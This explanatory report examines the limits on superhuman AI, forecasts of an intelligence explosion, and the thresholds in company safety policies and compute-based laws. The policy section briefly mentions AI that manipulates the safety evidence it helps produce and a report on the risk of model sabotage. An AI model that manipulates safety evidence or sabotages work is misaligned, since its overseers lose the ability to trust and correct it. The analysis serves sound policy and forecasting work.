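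The blog Second Thoughts leaves open whether superhuman AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI research. The answer depends on whether researchers are missing breakthroughs that their existing data support. If progress comes mainly from a long series of small experiments, greater intelligence would help little. The blog also questions whether a million Einsteins could all do Einstein's kind of work on one project, since most would do routine jobs or wait for results.

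Genewein and colleagues raise a different worry, the "abstraction barrier". Current AI learns mostly from human writing, so it may be good at combining human concepts but unable to form new ones. They doubt that a modern model trained only on science from before Newton could develop general relativity. If AI can't overcome this barrier, it won't match the best physicists at physics, and it may never qualify as very generally superhuman. The barrier is therefore a reason to doubt that such a system will exist, but it doesn't reduce the minimum we can expect from one that does.

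### What physics and mathematics rule out

A very capable AI would still have to obey physical laws. No signal travels faster than light, so a message sent along the Earth's surface needs at least 67 milliseconds to reach the opposite side. That would slightly delay coordination between copies of an AI that far apart, but the delay is only about a third of a person's reaction time, which is about 200 milliseconds.

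Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, known as Landauer's limit. At room temperature, a one-gigawatt power station could power at most about 3.5 × 10<sup>29</sup> erasures a second. Even if each useful operation erased a thousand bits, that would be enough to match 3.5 billion human brains, using Bostrom's high estimate of how much a brain computes. Engineers are nowhere near this limit, but it leaves plenty of room above human ability.

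#### Time and observation

A system can avoid waiting for an experiment, such as the ten-year drug study described earlier, only if it can simulate the process accurately enough. Genewein and colleagues doubt that organisms, economies and the weather can be simulated that accurately. Building things also takes time, energy and materials.

Simulation fails partly because nobody can measure the starting conditions exactly. AI Impacts works through the example of a pinball bouncing between round disks, where each bounce makes any error in the ball's position about five times larger. If *e* is the initial error, the error after *n* bounces is

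*e* × 5<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose a forecaster's measurement of a pinball's position is off by the size of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre. After 12 bounces the error has grown 244 million times, to about 2.4 centimetres, and the forecaster no longer knows which way the ball will go. If the initial error is a thousandth of a millimetre, the forecast fails after about six bounces. Measuring ten thousand times more precisely therefore gains only about six more bounces, and nobody can measure a pinball's position more precisely than the size of an atom.

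This kind of system is called chaotic. According to AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, proving that a system is chaotic also shows that it offers diminishing returns to intelligence. But we can often still predict a chaotic system's statistics. For example, we may be able to predict how often the pinball will land in each hole, even though we can't predict where it will be after 50 bounces. A superhuman AI might make these statistical predictions better than we can.

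*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes how Anderson and Lawrence, both critics of fast-moving AI scenarios, use the limits of prediction to argue that intelligence itself has limits. They are right that no mind can predict far into a chaotic future, but human forecasters may still be well short of that limit.

#### Hard calculations

Computer scientists have shown that some problems need enormous amounts of calculation. Chess has about 5 × 10<sup>44</sup> legal positions. Checking them all at a billion billion per second would take about a billion times the age of the universe. A proof of perfect play might need only a small fraction of them, but checking even a millionth would take a thousand times the age of the universe. Genewein and colleagues therefore conclude that a superintelligence won't play provably perfect chess.

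Perfect play in chess would add little, because programs on home computers already play well enough to beat every human and perhaps to draw with a perfect player. Other hard problems are similar. Every known method for finding the shortest delivery route through any given set of towns takes enormously more computation as towns are added, but ordinary software can usually find a route within a few percent of the shortest, so a haulage firm would gain almost nothing from the perfect answer.

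A hard calculation can often be avoided. Trying every possible 128-bit encryption key would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion keys a second, so attackers rarely try. Instead, they look for a mistake in the software or trick someone into revealing the password, and the mathematical limit on guessing keys doesn't prevent either.

The limits of logic are just as firm and rule out even less. Turing proved that no method can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. But an engineer usually needs to know this about one particular program, and can rewrite that program if the answer is unclear.

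#### Why nobody can read off what is possible

To be useful, a limit would have to rule out even a good approximation. Theorists have such results for some problems, but Genewein and colleagues think much less is known about approximations than about exact solutions. They also argue that people often can't know how good an approximation will be until somebody finds it.

The argument uses data compression. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces a file exactly is 10,000 bits long. The best program half that length may get nearly everything right if the file is a simple pattern with some random errors, but it may do no better than guessing if the file is well encrypted. In general, the only way to find out how well a shorter program can do is to run all of them, and some may never stop. Compressing data well and predicting it well are closely related, so the same uncertainty applies to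 prediction, and to any AI that relies on it.

This is also a worst-case result, and some individual problems may be much easier to assess than files in general. Genewein and colleagues warn against reading too much into worst-case results. They accept that the argument doesn't make superhuman AI completely unpredictable and recommend measuring how ability changes as systems grow, using theory to support the measurements.

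Limits are more informative when people are already close to them. A solar panel that turns a fifth of the sunlight into electricity can become at most five times more efficient, whoever designs it. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that physicists understand energy so well that people would already have considered any energy technology a superintelligence built, including fusion power or superconducting cables.

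Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) describes a disagreement about how much comfort to take from physical limits. Sceptics say that intelligence can't make the impossible possible. Others reply that a chimpanzee in a tree might feel safe from people because it could never foresee ladders, chainsaws or helicopters.

The chimpanzee comparison is a good reason not to trust our sense of what is impossible. But it isn't evidence that any particular feat is possible, because a chimpanzee would be right to think that people can't travel faster than light. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* adds that even people do things that seem impossible. Trevor Rainbolt, who is famous for recognising places from photographs, correctly placed a picture of nothing but blue sky in Indonesia. The picture evidently contained enough information to do this, though most people would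 have been sure that it didn't.

### Four predictions compared

These arguments give very different answers for different tasks:

| Prediction | In favour | Against | How safe is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It beats any human at chess | Clear goal, real opponent and enough headroom | It may have a rare weakness that someone finds | Very safe, since programs already do |
| It runs a company better than people | Management is mostly cognitive work, and companies make visible mistakes | Customers, factories and courts stay slow, and rivals may have the same AI | Fairly safe against human managers, but not against rivals with AI |
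| It cures ageing | A huge amount of expert work, and no known law forbids it | Experiments take time, and a good treatment may not exist | Unknown |
| It predicts each day's weather a month ahead | Better models and more measurements | Small errors grow until the forecast is useless | Almost certainly false |

The weather prediction fails because day-by-day forecasts have a limit, which meteorologists generally put at about two weeks. A very capable AI might get closer to that limit than we do, or predict more accurately whether the coming month will be unusually wet. But it could still only give the odds of rain on a particular day next month.

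For the company, the answer depends on whether "better" means better run or more profitable. By definition, the AI would make better decisions than human managers with the same information, except on any task that is among the few exceptions. But if every competitor buys the same AI, the company may be much better run than it is today without making more profit.

Ageing is the hardest of the four to judge. A laboratory mouse lives for about two and a half years, so a full test of whether a treatment lengthens its life takes about that long. Ten rounds of tests, each building on the last, would take 25 years. Ten thousand copies of an AI could design thousands of treatments to test side by side in each round, but each round would still take just as long. A reliable early sign that a treatment was working could cut each round to months, and finding one is the kind of problem that so much extra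 research might solve. Anyone who expects a cure within a few years is assuming that such a sign exists and that results in mice carry over to people.

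## Can the arrival and growth of such systems be forecast?

Forecasters try to estimate when a very generally superhuman AI might arrive, and how long AI would take to get there from the level of the best human experts. They mostly do this by extending past trends, modelling how AI could speed up AI research, or asking experts. All their data come from AI that is still less capable than the best humans overall, so they need extra assumptions to forecast more capable systems.

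### Extending past trends

Computing power is the easiest trend to extend, because it has grown fairly steadily for decades. Genewein and colleagues combine it with progress in algorithms into one quantity, effective compute. If a new algorithm gets the same result with half the calculation, it counts as a doubling of the hardware. Each year, computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold, so effective compute grows by

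1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

which they round down to tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. For each copy of an AI that companies can run today, they could then run more copies than there are people.

Errors in the three rates multiply too. Some estimates put algorithmic progress at sixfold a year, which would raise the total to 22.5-fold a year. After ten years, the higher estimate would be more than 3,000 times the lower one.

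Spending can't grow 2.5-fold a year forever, but Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of a fixed amount of AI work to fall at least fourfold a year even without that growth. At a fourfold fall each year, a job that needs a billion dollars of computing today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. This forecast is about the cost of today's abilities and doesn't require AI to become more capable.

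Forecasting superhuman AI also requires estimating how much the extra compute would increase ability. If compute grows tenfold a year and each equal step in ability takes ten times as much compute as the last, ability rises one step a year. If ability is proportional to compute, it grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues think a definitive answer is impossible. Researchers have found "scaling laws", formulas that predict how performance improves with compute, but these hold over a limited range and some simple ones have broken down. Another limitation is that they predict scores on existing tests, most of which top out near or below the level of the best humans.

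An older method avoids the problem by using the human brain as a reference point. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, based on when computers would match the brain, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning to predict it would arrive in the late 2020s. AI Futures Project thinks these forecasts have held up well compared with others from the time. But like Bostrom's hardware estimate, this method can only estimate when computers will match the brain.

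Revenue has a similar limit. The leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year in late 2025, and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. If that growth continued, it would reach $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031, close to the size of today's world economy. After that, revenue couldn't keep growing fourfold a year unless the economy did too. We also couldn't tell from revenue whether the companies' AI was as good as the best experts or much better.

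### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Model, which the project released in December 2025, is meant to forecast progress past that point. It simulates an AI company many times with different guesses for the uncertain quantities. Some guesses come from data and the rest from intuition.

#### Automating the coding

The model first estimates when AI could replace all of a company's programmers, a milestone called the "automated coder". It extrapolates METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, to a length the forecaster thinks is enough. It then adjusts for slower growth in chips and staff, for help from AI itself, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon comes more easily than the last.

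The required task length is a matter of judgement. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate from three years of human work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With the horizon doubling every four months, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months.

The choice of tasks matters more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check is about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. Its author had expected it to be about four times as long. At the same doubling rate, a factor of 20 equals 17 months of progress. On randomly chosen work inside AI companies, the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks, which equals four to six months less progress.

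Partly for such reasons, the project has looked for other ways to forecast the date. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. If programmers now work 1.5 times as fast, repeatedly doubling the amount above 1 gives uplifts of 2, 3, 5 and 9. Uplift measures usefulness more directly than a time horizon does, but it stops being informative once there are no programmers left to speed up.

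#### Automating research taste

An automated coder can run experiments quickly, but someone still has to choose good ones and learn from the results. The model's term for this skill is "research taste". An AI that can do the coding and matches the best human researcher's taste is a "superhuman AI researcher", and the company no longer needs human researchers to make progress.

How long this takes depends on how good AI's research taste is when coding is automated, how quickly that taste improves, and how much a shortage of chips for experiments holds the company back. Automated coding helps less as that shortage becomes the main constraint. A company with better taste learns more from each experiment, so taste can keep speeding up research after coding has stopped doing so.

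#### Going beyond human researchers

In the last stage, AI improves AI without human help. The model tracks this progress from superhuman research ability to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months' preparation. The final milestone is artificial superintelligence (ASI), which must exceed the best humans by twice their lead over the median professional.

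The project measures these leads in standard deviations. If the best human is 5 standard deviations above the median professional, an ASI has to be 15 above. If ability followed a bell curve, fewer than one person in 10<sup>50</sup> would reach that level, so the project imagines drawing people from an unlimited number of parallel Earths.

Evidence is lacking for this stage. To estimate how quickly research taste improves, the project looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. This requires assuming that the pace above that range is related to the pace within it. Kokotajlo trusts the model's estimates of this last stage less than its dates for automated coding. He expected little new evidence within a year, and thought that disagreements about how to build such a model mattered more than the numbers put into it.

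#### How fast would it happen?

Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, published both its results with his preferred settings and his own adjusted estimates:

| Time from automated coder to ASI | Model | Lifland's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than three years | 43% | 60% |

He raised the three-year figure mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs and builds chips or automates the wider economy. These would take effect more slowly than better software, but could keep an intelligence explosion going when it was running out of computing power. He also thought companies with almost unlimited AI labour would switch to research that needs fewer chips. His estimate leaves a 40% chance that the process takes three years or more, or never finishes.

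In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) instead relied mainly on how fast researchers have reduced the computing power needed for a given level of performance. They guessed that there was about a 60% chance that better software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time.

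The two forecasts are hard to compare because Davidson and Houlden measured years of ordinary progress, while Lifland used milestones. If going from an automated coder to ASI would take about ten years of ordinary progress, their 20% is a little below his 30% for the first year. If it would take three, they were much more confident than he was. Nobody knows the actual number. The forecasts also start from different points, since Davidson and Houlden's AI can already do all of AI research.

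### How the forecasts changed in 2026

The project's dates have moved in both directions. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, along with a model that predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028. The December 2025 model moved the superhuman coder to about 2032. Most of the delay came from correcting the model, and fixing how it represented automated research changed the project's views more than new data did. The old version contained a bug and assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, progress would stay twice as fast, even though discoveries get harder to make.

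The Japanese technology editor 一色 reported in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the new model's representative dates were May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for ASI. The dates then began to move earlier again. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had gone from late 2029 to mid-2028, because AI had improved at coding faster than he expected. The August update used new methods and shortened the project's timelines slightly.

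The largest change followed METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI. All the forecasters in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030. The forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. They calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

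A single report therefore did much to move an experienced forecaster's date by three years. This is reasonable if the report is right, since an observed feedback loop is much better evidence than an assumed one. But outsiders can't check the report properly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic withheld the most important evidence, which it said could help competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but found it hard to say by how much. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is among the most alarmed, called for far more and better concrete evidence.

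Zvi thinks forecasters were right to shorten their timelines but that some people have overreacted. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He argues that observations of past progress are noisy, and that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a lot. He also thinks forecasters should have updated months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described a similar pace.

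METR's finding is about progress on well-specified tests at a company where people still do much of the research. It is more relevant to when AI might take over that research than to how capable AI would become afterwards.

### Ten doublings

A simple calculation shows why forecasts of the last stage differ so much. Suppose the first doubling of AI ability takes one period, and each further doubling takes *b* times as long as the one before. Unless *b* is exactly 1, the time for *n* doublings is

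*T* = (1 − *b*<sup>*n*</sup>) / (1 − *b*)

| Each doubling takes | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times as long as the last | 4.5 periods | 4.9 periods |
| 0.95 times as long | 8.0 periods | 12.8 periods |
| Exactly as long | 10 periods | 20 periods |
| 1.05 times as long | 12.6 periods | 33 periods |
| 1.2 times as long | 26 periods | 187 periods |

If the first doubling takes six months, ability grows about a thousandfold in just over two years when *b* is 0.8, and in 13 years when it is 1.2. The next thousandfold increase takes less than three months when *b* is 0.8 and about 80 years when it is 1.2.

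The AI Futures Model's middle estimate of *b* is close to 1.2 if only better research taste drives progress. But *b* was below 1 in 38% of its simulations, and below 0.7 in 17%. More chips and better coding would also speed up progress, so it wouldn't necessarily slow down in practice if *b* were 1.2.

Measuring *b* early enough to be useful would be hard. After a first doubling of six months, the second would take about 173 days if *b* is 0.95 and 192 days if it is 1.05. Someone would have to measure AI ability precisely enough to notice a difference of less than three weeks.

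Economists' models of research give some idea of what *b* depends on. Ord describes a version in which AI does all the research and *A* is its efficiency, so that higher efficiency means more AI workers on the same chips. If the number of chips stays fixed, efficiency improves at the rate

*kA*<sup>*r*</sup>, where *r* = 1 + λ − β

Here *k* is a constant, λ measures how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In this model, *b* equals 2<sup>1 − *r*</sup>. Suppose λ is 0.8, so doubling the researchers less than doubles their output. Each doubling then takes 0.81 times as long as the last if β is 0.5, and 1.23 times as long if β is 1.1. Whether doublings speed up or slow down therefore depends on how fast AI research runs out of easy discoveries, including discoveries no human researcher has come near.

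Ord adds that a model of efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, rather than in intelligence. AI could also make its successors smarter, so the model's result may be a lower bound on how fast progress could be.

### Does the choice of measure matter?

The calculation assumes that people know what it means to double ability. Ord uses chess to show that the apparent rate of growth depends on the scale. Researchers often describe chess programs as improving linearly, because their Elo ratings rise by a similar amount each year. But the Elo scale is logarithmic, so a program that gains 50 points a year also raises its odds of beating a fixed opponent by a third every year, which is exponential growth. Ord sees no clear reason to prefer one description to the other.

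The same choice can make an explosion look like a slowdown. Take the case where each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last, and let a second measure simply count the doublings so far, much as an Elo rating would. The count itself doubles as follows:

| Count rises from | Periods taken |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.80 |
| 2 to 4 | 1.15 |
| 4 to 8 | 1.21 |
| 8 to 16 | 0.70 |
| 16 to 32 | 0.14 |

Someone who followed this measure up to a count of 8 would conclude that each doubling was taking longer and might forecast slow progress, even though the same AI was doubling faster each time on the original measure.

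Some conclusions are the same on both measures. In this example, both ability on the original measure and the count would pass every finite level within five periods. Ord shows that this agreement holds for any two measures that can only grow without limit together. People who disagree about whether progress is linear or exponential can therefore still agree on whether it is heading for a singularity, the point at which a model predicts infinite growth in a finite time. They may still disagree about whether growth is faster than exponential, because the answer can depend on the measure.

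His other main result also holds on either measure. "Generation time" is his term for the time it takes to build a better AI and use it to build the next one. If this can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations can be completed by any given date. Each generation adds a finite improvement, so there is no singularity, however large the improvements become. With *b* at 0.8 and a first doubling of six months, the twentieth doubling would take less than three days. A company that needed a month to train each model could match that pace only if every model brought more than ten doublings.

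The usual equations miss this because they treat improvement as continuous. They also make it easy to read too much into a few data points. If a measure of ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially. If that pattern continued, ability would increase about 310-fold in a year but never reach a singularity. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what happens outside that range.

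A more serious problem is that measures of AI progress may not rise together. Effective compute could grow without limit while AI remained poor at work whose quality nobody can score. Forecasters would then predict superintelligence if they used effective compute, but not if they tested AI on that work. Very generally superhuman AI has to excel at virtually all cognitive tasks, so this is probably the most important way a forecast could be wrong even if its trend continued.

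Fast progress could still be dangerous. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, the world would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

### What do experts expect?

Most surveys ask when AI will match people, but a few have asked how long it would then take to surpass them. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups of researchers for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked respondents to assume that a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to estimate how likely it was that, within two years and within thirty years after that point, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions".

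Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied. The median answer was a 10% probability within two years and 75% within thirty years. Among the 29 who replied from a list of the hundred most cited AI researchers, the medians were 5% and 50%.

The wording is close to Greenblatt's top rung because it includes "greatly" and "every human". But it requires success in only "most" professions, and it starts from the level of a typical person rather than the best expert. Only about a third of those invited replied, and people with strong views about superintelligence may have been more likely to reply.

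In 2022, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied, though only some of them saw each question. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within thirty years of machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 60%.

Both surveys suggest that researchers thought a large further gain was more likely than not within a few decades, but unlikely within two years. Lifland's estimate of 60% within three years is much higher. His forecast starts with an AI built to speed up AI research, whereas the survey questions are about machines that can do ordinary jobs, so the gap may partly reflect different views of how soon AI would begin to improve itself. The surveys also predate most of the evidence he used.

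Experts' forecasts of such systems can change quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between surveys only a year apart, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Almost no past forecasts of this kind have reached their target dates, so nobody can tell which experts to trust. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to decide which futures to prepare for, as military planners do with possible wars, instead of planning around one date.

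### What could stop progress near human level?

Many kinds of growth start exponentially and level off when something runs short. Ord expects an intelligence explosion to do the same. He suggests progress may first accelerate as AI takes over the research, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. Forecasters disagree about whether it would level off far above human ability or close to it.

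#### Too few chips for experiments

A million AI researchers could have more ideas than a company can test, so progress might depend on how fast the company gets new chips. The usual reply is that better researchers choose better experiments and need fewer of them. The AI Futures Model includes this effect, and in its middle case, choosing better experiments still isn't enough to make each doubling faster than the last. Progress would then depend partly on the supply of chips, but it wouldn't have to stop at human level.

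#### Steps that can't be hurried

Some of the work of improving AI has to happen in sequence. According to Ord, designing a new way to print chips can take decades and improving how a model is trained can take months, while AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds. That software is only a small part of what makes AI better, so rewriting it would probably stop producing improvements unless the slower work advanced too.

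This limits how fast ability grows more than how far it can grow. If each generation is 50% better than the last and takes six months, ability grows 2.25-fold a year. If AI cuts that time to one month and can cut it no further, ability grows about 130-fold a year. This growth would be exponential, with no singularity, but it would still take AI far past people within a year or two if nothing else got in the way.

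#### Work that nobody can score

Much recent AI progress has come from rewarding systems for correctly solving problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord warns that performance may level off on tasks where no such check exists. Redwood Research found a gap between easily checked programming and other tasks, which is consistent with this warning. An AI could become vastly superhuman at mathematics and programming but only match people at judging a business plan or a political speech.

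One reply is that progress in AI research is fairly easy to check, since researchers can test whether a new model does better than the old one. AI might therefore automate that research first and then find new ways to learn skills that are harder to check. But AI research also requires research taste, which is hard to score because a promising direction can take months to produce results. If AI can't learn taste from checkable problems, it may get stuck before it finds those new ways to learn.

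#### Learning from experience

Kokotajlo is unimpressed by most claims that current methods have reached a limit, because AI has overcome so many supposed limits in the past ten years. He takes two limits more seriously: current AI needs far more examples than a person to learn something, and it doesn't keep learning on the job as people do.

He thinks developers might work around both missing abilities. A company can collect experience from all the running copies of its AI at once, which may make up for how little each copy learns. It can also give the AI large files of notes and retrain it regularly. He adds that AI may not need either ability to speed up AI research, and that the faster research could then produce both. This is plausible for routine research. But if finding a better way to learn takes years of accumulated experience, AI may need the missing ability before it can invent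 it.

#### Human concepts

Genewein and colleagues use the term "abstraction barrier" for the worry that AI trained on human writing can't form new concepts. Of the possible barriers to AI progress, this one would stop it closest to human level. If it held, more copies and faster chips would help AI explore existing ideas but not add new ones.

The main reply is that AI can learn by acting in simulations and in the real world, as well as from human writing. Genewein and colleagues mention this as a possible answer to the shortage of good training data. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess and Go entirely by playing against itself, and it found strategies that surprised experts. But the rules of a game define every position and determine who has won. Physicists have no such rules when they invent a concept, so success in games is only weak evidence that AI could invent concepts in physics.

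OpenAI's mathematical results don't settle the matter either. Its unreleased model appears to have proved things no person had, but at least the best-known results answer questions people had already asked, in terms people had already defined. Training a model only on old science, as in the pre-Newton example, would be a better test. But it would be hard to keep later knowledge out of the training data, and a failure might only mean the model was too small.

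#### Other ceilings

An explosion could also end when it reaches the limits of current chips or neural networks, even if better designs are possible. Ord adds that AI systems might become too large and complicated to keep improving, or that the first system to improve itself might have flaws that hold back all its successors. The physical limits on computing are far above the human brain's capacity, so they give little reason to expect progress to stop near human level, but these earlier limits could fall at almost any level.

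The replies to them rely on AI finding a way around, as human engineers have often done when one kind of chip or algorithm stopped improving. A system that got stuck slightly above the best experts would still be an enormous research force, and could spend years looking for a better design. But if it got stuck because it could not find one, those years might not help. Ord therefore doubts that every intelligence explosion would have to end at the same level.

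## How do company policies and laws deal with a level they cannot define?

Companies and governments are already making rules for very capable AI, although nobody has settled where superhuman ability begins or how to measure it. Some leave the top level unspecified until they know more. Others set thresholds by how much AI speeds up research or how much computing power is used to train it. Politicians and campaigners often use a broad word such as "superintelligence" and put off defining it exactly.

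### Leaving the top level blank

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks from its AI. The policy's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. According to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, they start at ASL-1, for systems with very basic abilities, and higher levels require stricter safeguards. The example for ASL-1 is a chess-playing bot, so a program can be superhuman at chess and still be at the lowest level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its systems reached the next level.

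Greenblatt complained in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* that Anthropic had not defined any level above ASL-3, and that confusion about the higher levels had already caused misunderstandings. He guessed that a 10x AI would be late ASL-4 or early ASL-5 and that TED-AI should be "ASL-5 or higher", but he made no guess for very generally superhuman AI.

Anthropic intended to define each higher level by the safeguards it would need. This works if developers know which safeguards are enough. To choose safeguards for a system nobody understands, they would first have to know what the system could do, which the level was supposed to describe.

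Anthropic has since stopped trying to define the remaining levels of its scale. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026, it admits that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a system has passed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe. Anthropic now uses "ASL-3" mainly as the name of a set of protections it already has in place.

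Unlike a fixed list of tests, an argument can address dangers that nobody foresaw when the policy was written. But Anthropic acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument. It also warns that AI may eventually do much of the research behind these arguments and be able to manipulate the evidence. That problem would be worst with a very generally superhuman AI, because people could neither grade all of its work nor do the analysis without it.

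Anthropic has also weakened the promise itself. In its 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally, because if careful companies paused, the least careful ones might set the pace.

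A company can sometimes act without deciding whether its system has passed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, because it had promised one for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This approach is sensible when the precaution is easy to take, but companies are much less likely to follow it when the precaution is to stop training.

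Other thresholds in the policy name a specific harm instead of a level of general ability. One covers AI that could replace the rare specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon as destructive as COVID-19 or worse. Experts can at least discuss whether a given system meets that description. But the standard is still a human specialist, and the policy has no further threshold for a system that could design weapons no specialist would think of.

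### Judging AI by its effect on research

The threshold in Anthropic's policy closest to superhuman AI concerns automated research. A system crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. This second test also requires that automation plausibly caused much of the doubling and that the trend would likely lead to further acceleration.

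In the policy's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, threefold from more computing power and threefold from better algorithms. Doubling the rate of progress would mean two years' growth in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Anthropic clarified this in April 2026 because readers could have taken an earlier wording to mean doubling its researchers' productivity, an easier standard to meet.

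Greenblatt's formula for overall progress gives a rough idea of how much easier. The table shows how many times faster a company's staff would have to work to reach a given pace, under the three assumptions about scarce computing power used earlier:

| Pace of AI progress | Nothing lost | Half the gain lost | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times normal | 3.5x | 6x | 12x |
| 4 times normal | 8.5x | 16x | 72x |
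| 8 times normal | 18.5x | 36x | 342x |

On these assumptions, progress would double around the level of Greenblatt's 3x and 10x AIs. He compared those AIs to engineers, not to anything beyond the best experts, so Anthropic's strictest recommendations would apply well before AI became generally superhuman. This is reassuring if the company follows them.

The same threshold can't separate a slightly superhuman system from a vastly superhuman one, because both would be far past it. Anthropic could add thresholds at four and eight times the normal pace, but, as the last column shows, these would reveal little about the AI. The pace also depends on the company's supply of chips, so the same system might meet a threshold at a company with many chips but not at one with few.

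OpenAI set a higher bar in the Preparedness Framework it published in April 2025. An AI reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months.

If OpenAI waited to confirm this speed-up, the warning would come too late. Three months at five times the 2024 pace would bring as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 pace, so OpenAI would already have the more capable systems that the threshold was meant to warn about. OpenAI calls the speed-up the lagging indicator. The leading indicator, a superhuman research scientist, could give a warning in time, but someone has to decide what counts as superhuman.

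Even a speed-up that is already happening can be hard to measure. METR estimated Anthropic's recent speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times, a range that extends well below and well above a doubling. METR used a different baseline from the one in Anthropic's policy, but a range that wide would let people reasonably argue either way about whether the pace had doubled.

### Capping computing power

Before an AI system exists, regulators can know how much computing power a company plans to use to train it. Some laws already use training compute to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's SB 53 covers models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup>. These laws impose duties on developers but don't forbid larger models. Some researchers propose an international agreement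 to cap training until people can develop superintelligence safely.

An inspector can estimate the total from a few ordinary facts:

operations = chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

For example, if 10,000 chips that can each do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second run at 40% of capacity for 30 days, they perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. They also draw about seven megawatts, as much as several thousand homes, so they are hard to hide. An inspector can count the chips and read the electricity meter without understanding the AI or trusting the company's tests of it. A dishonest developer could still split the training among several sites, and a cap on training computation doesn't limit how many copies of the finished system its owner runs.

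Better algorithms cause a more lasting problem. If their efficiency grows threefold a year, the estimate Genewein and colleagues use, a fixed cap loses its force quickly:

| Years after the cap | What a run at the cap is worth in today's terms | Chips that match today's 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times the cap | 10,000 |
| 2 | 9 times | 1,111 |
| 5 | 243 times | 41 |
| 8 | 6,561 times | 2 |

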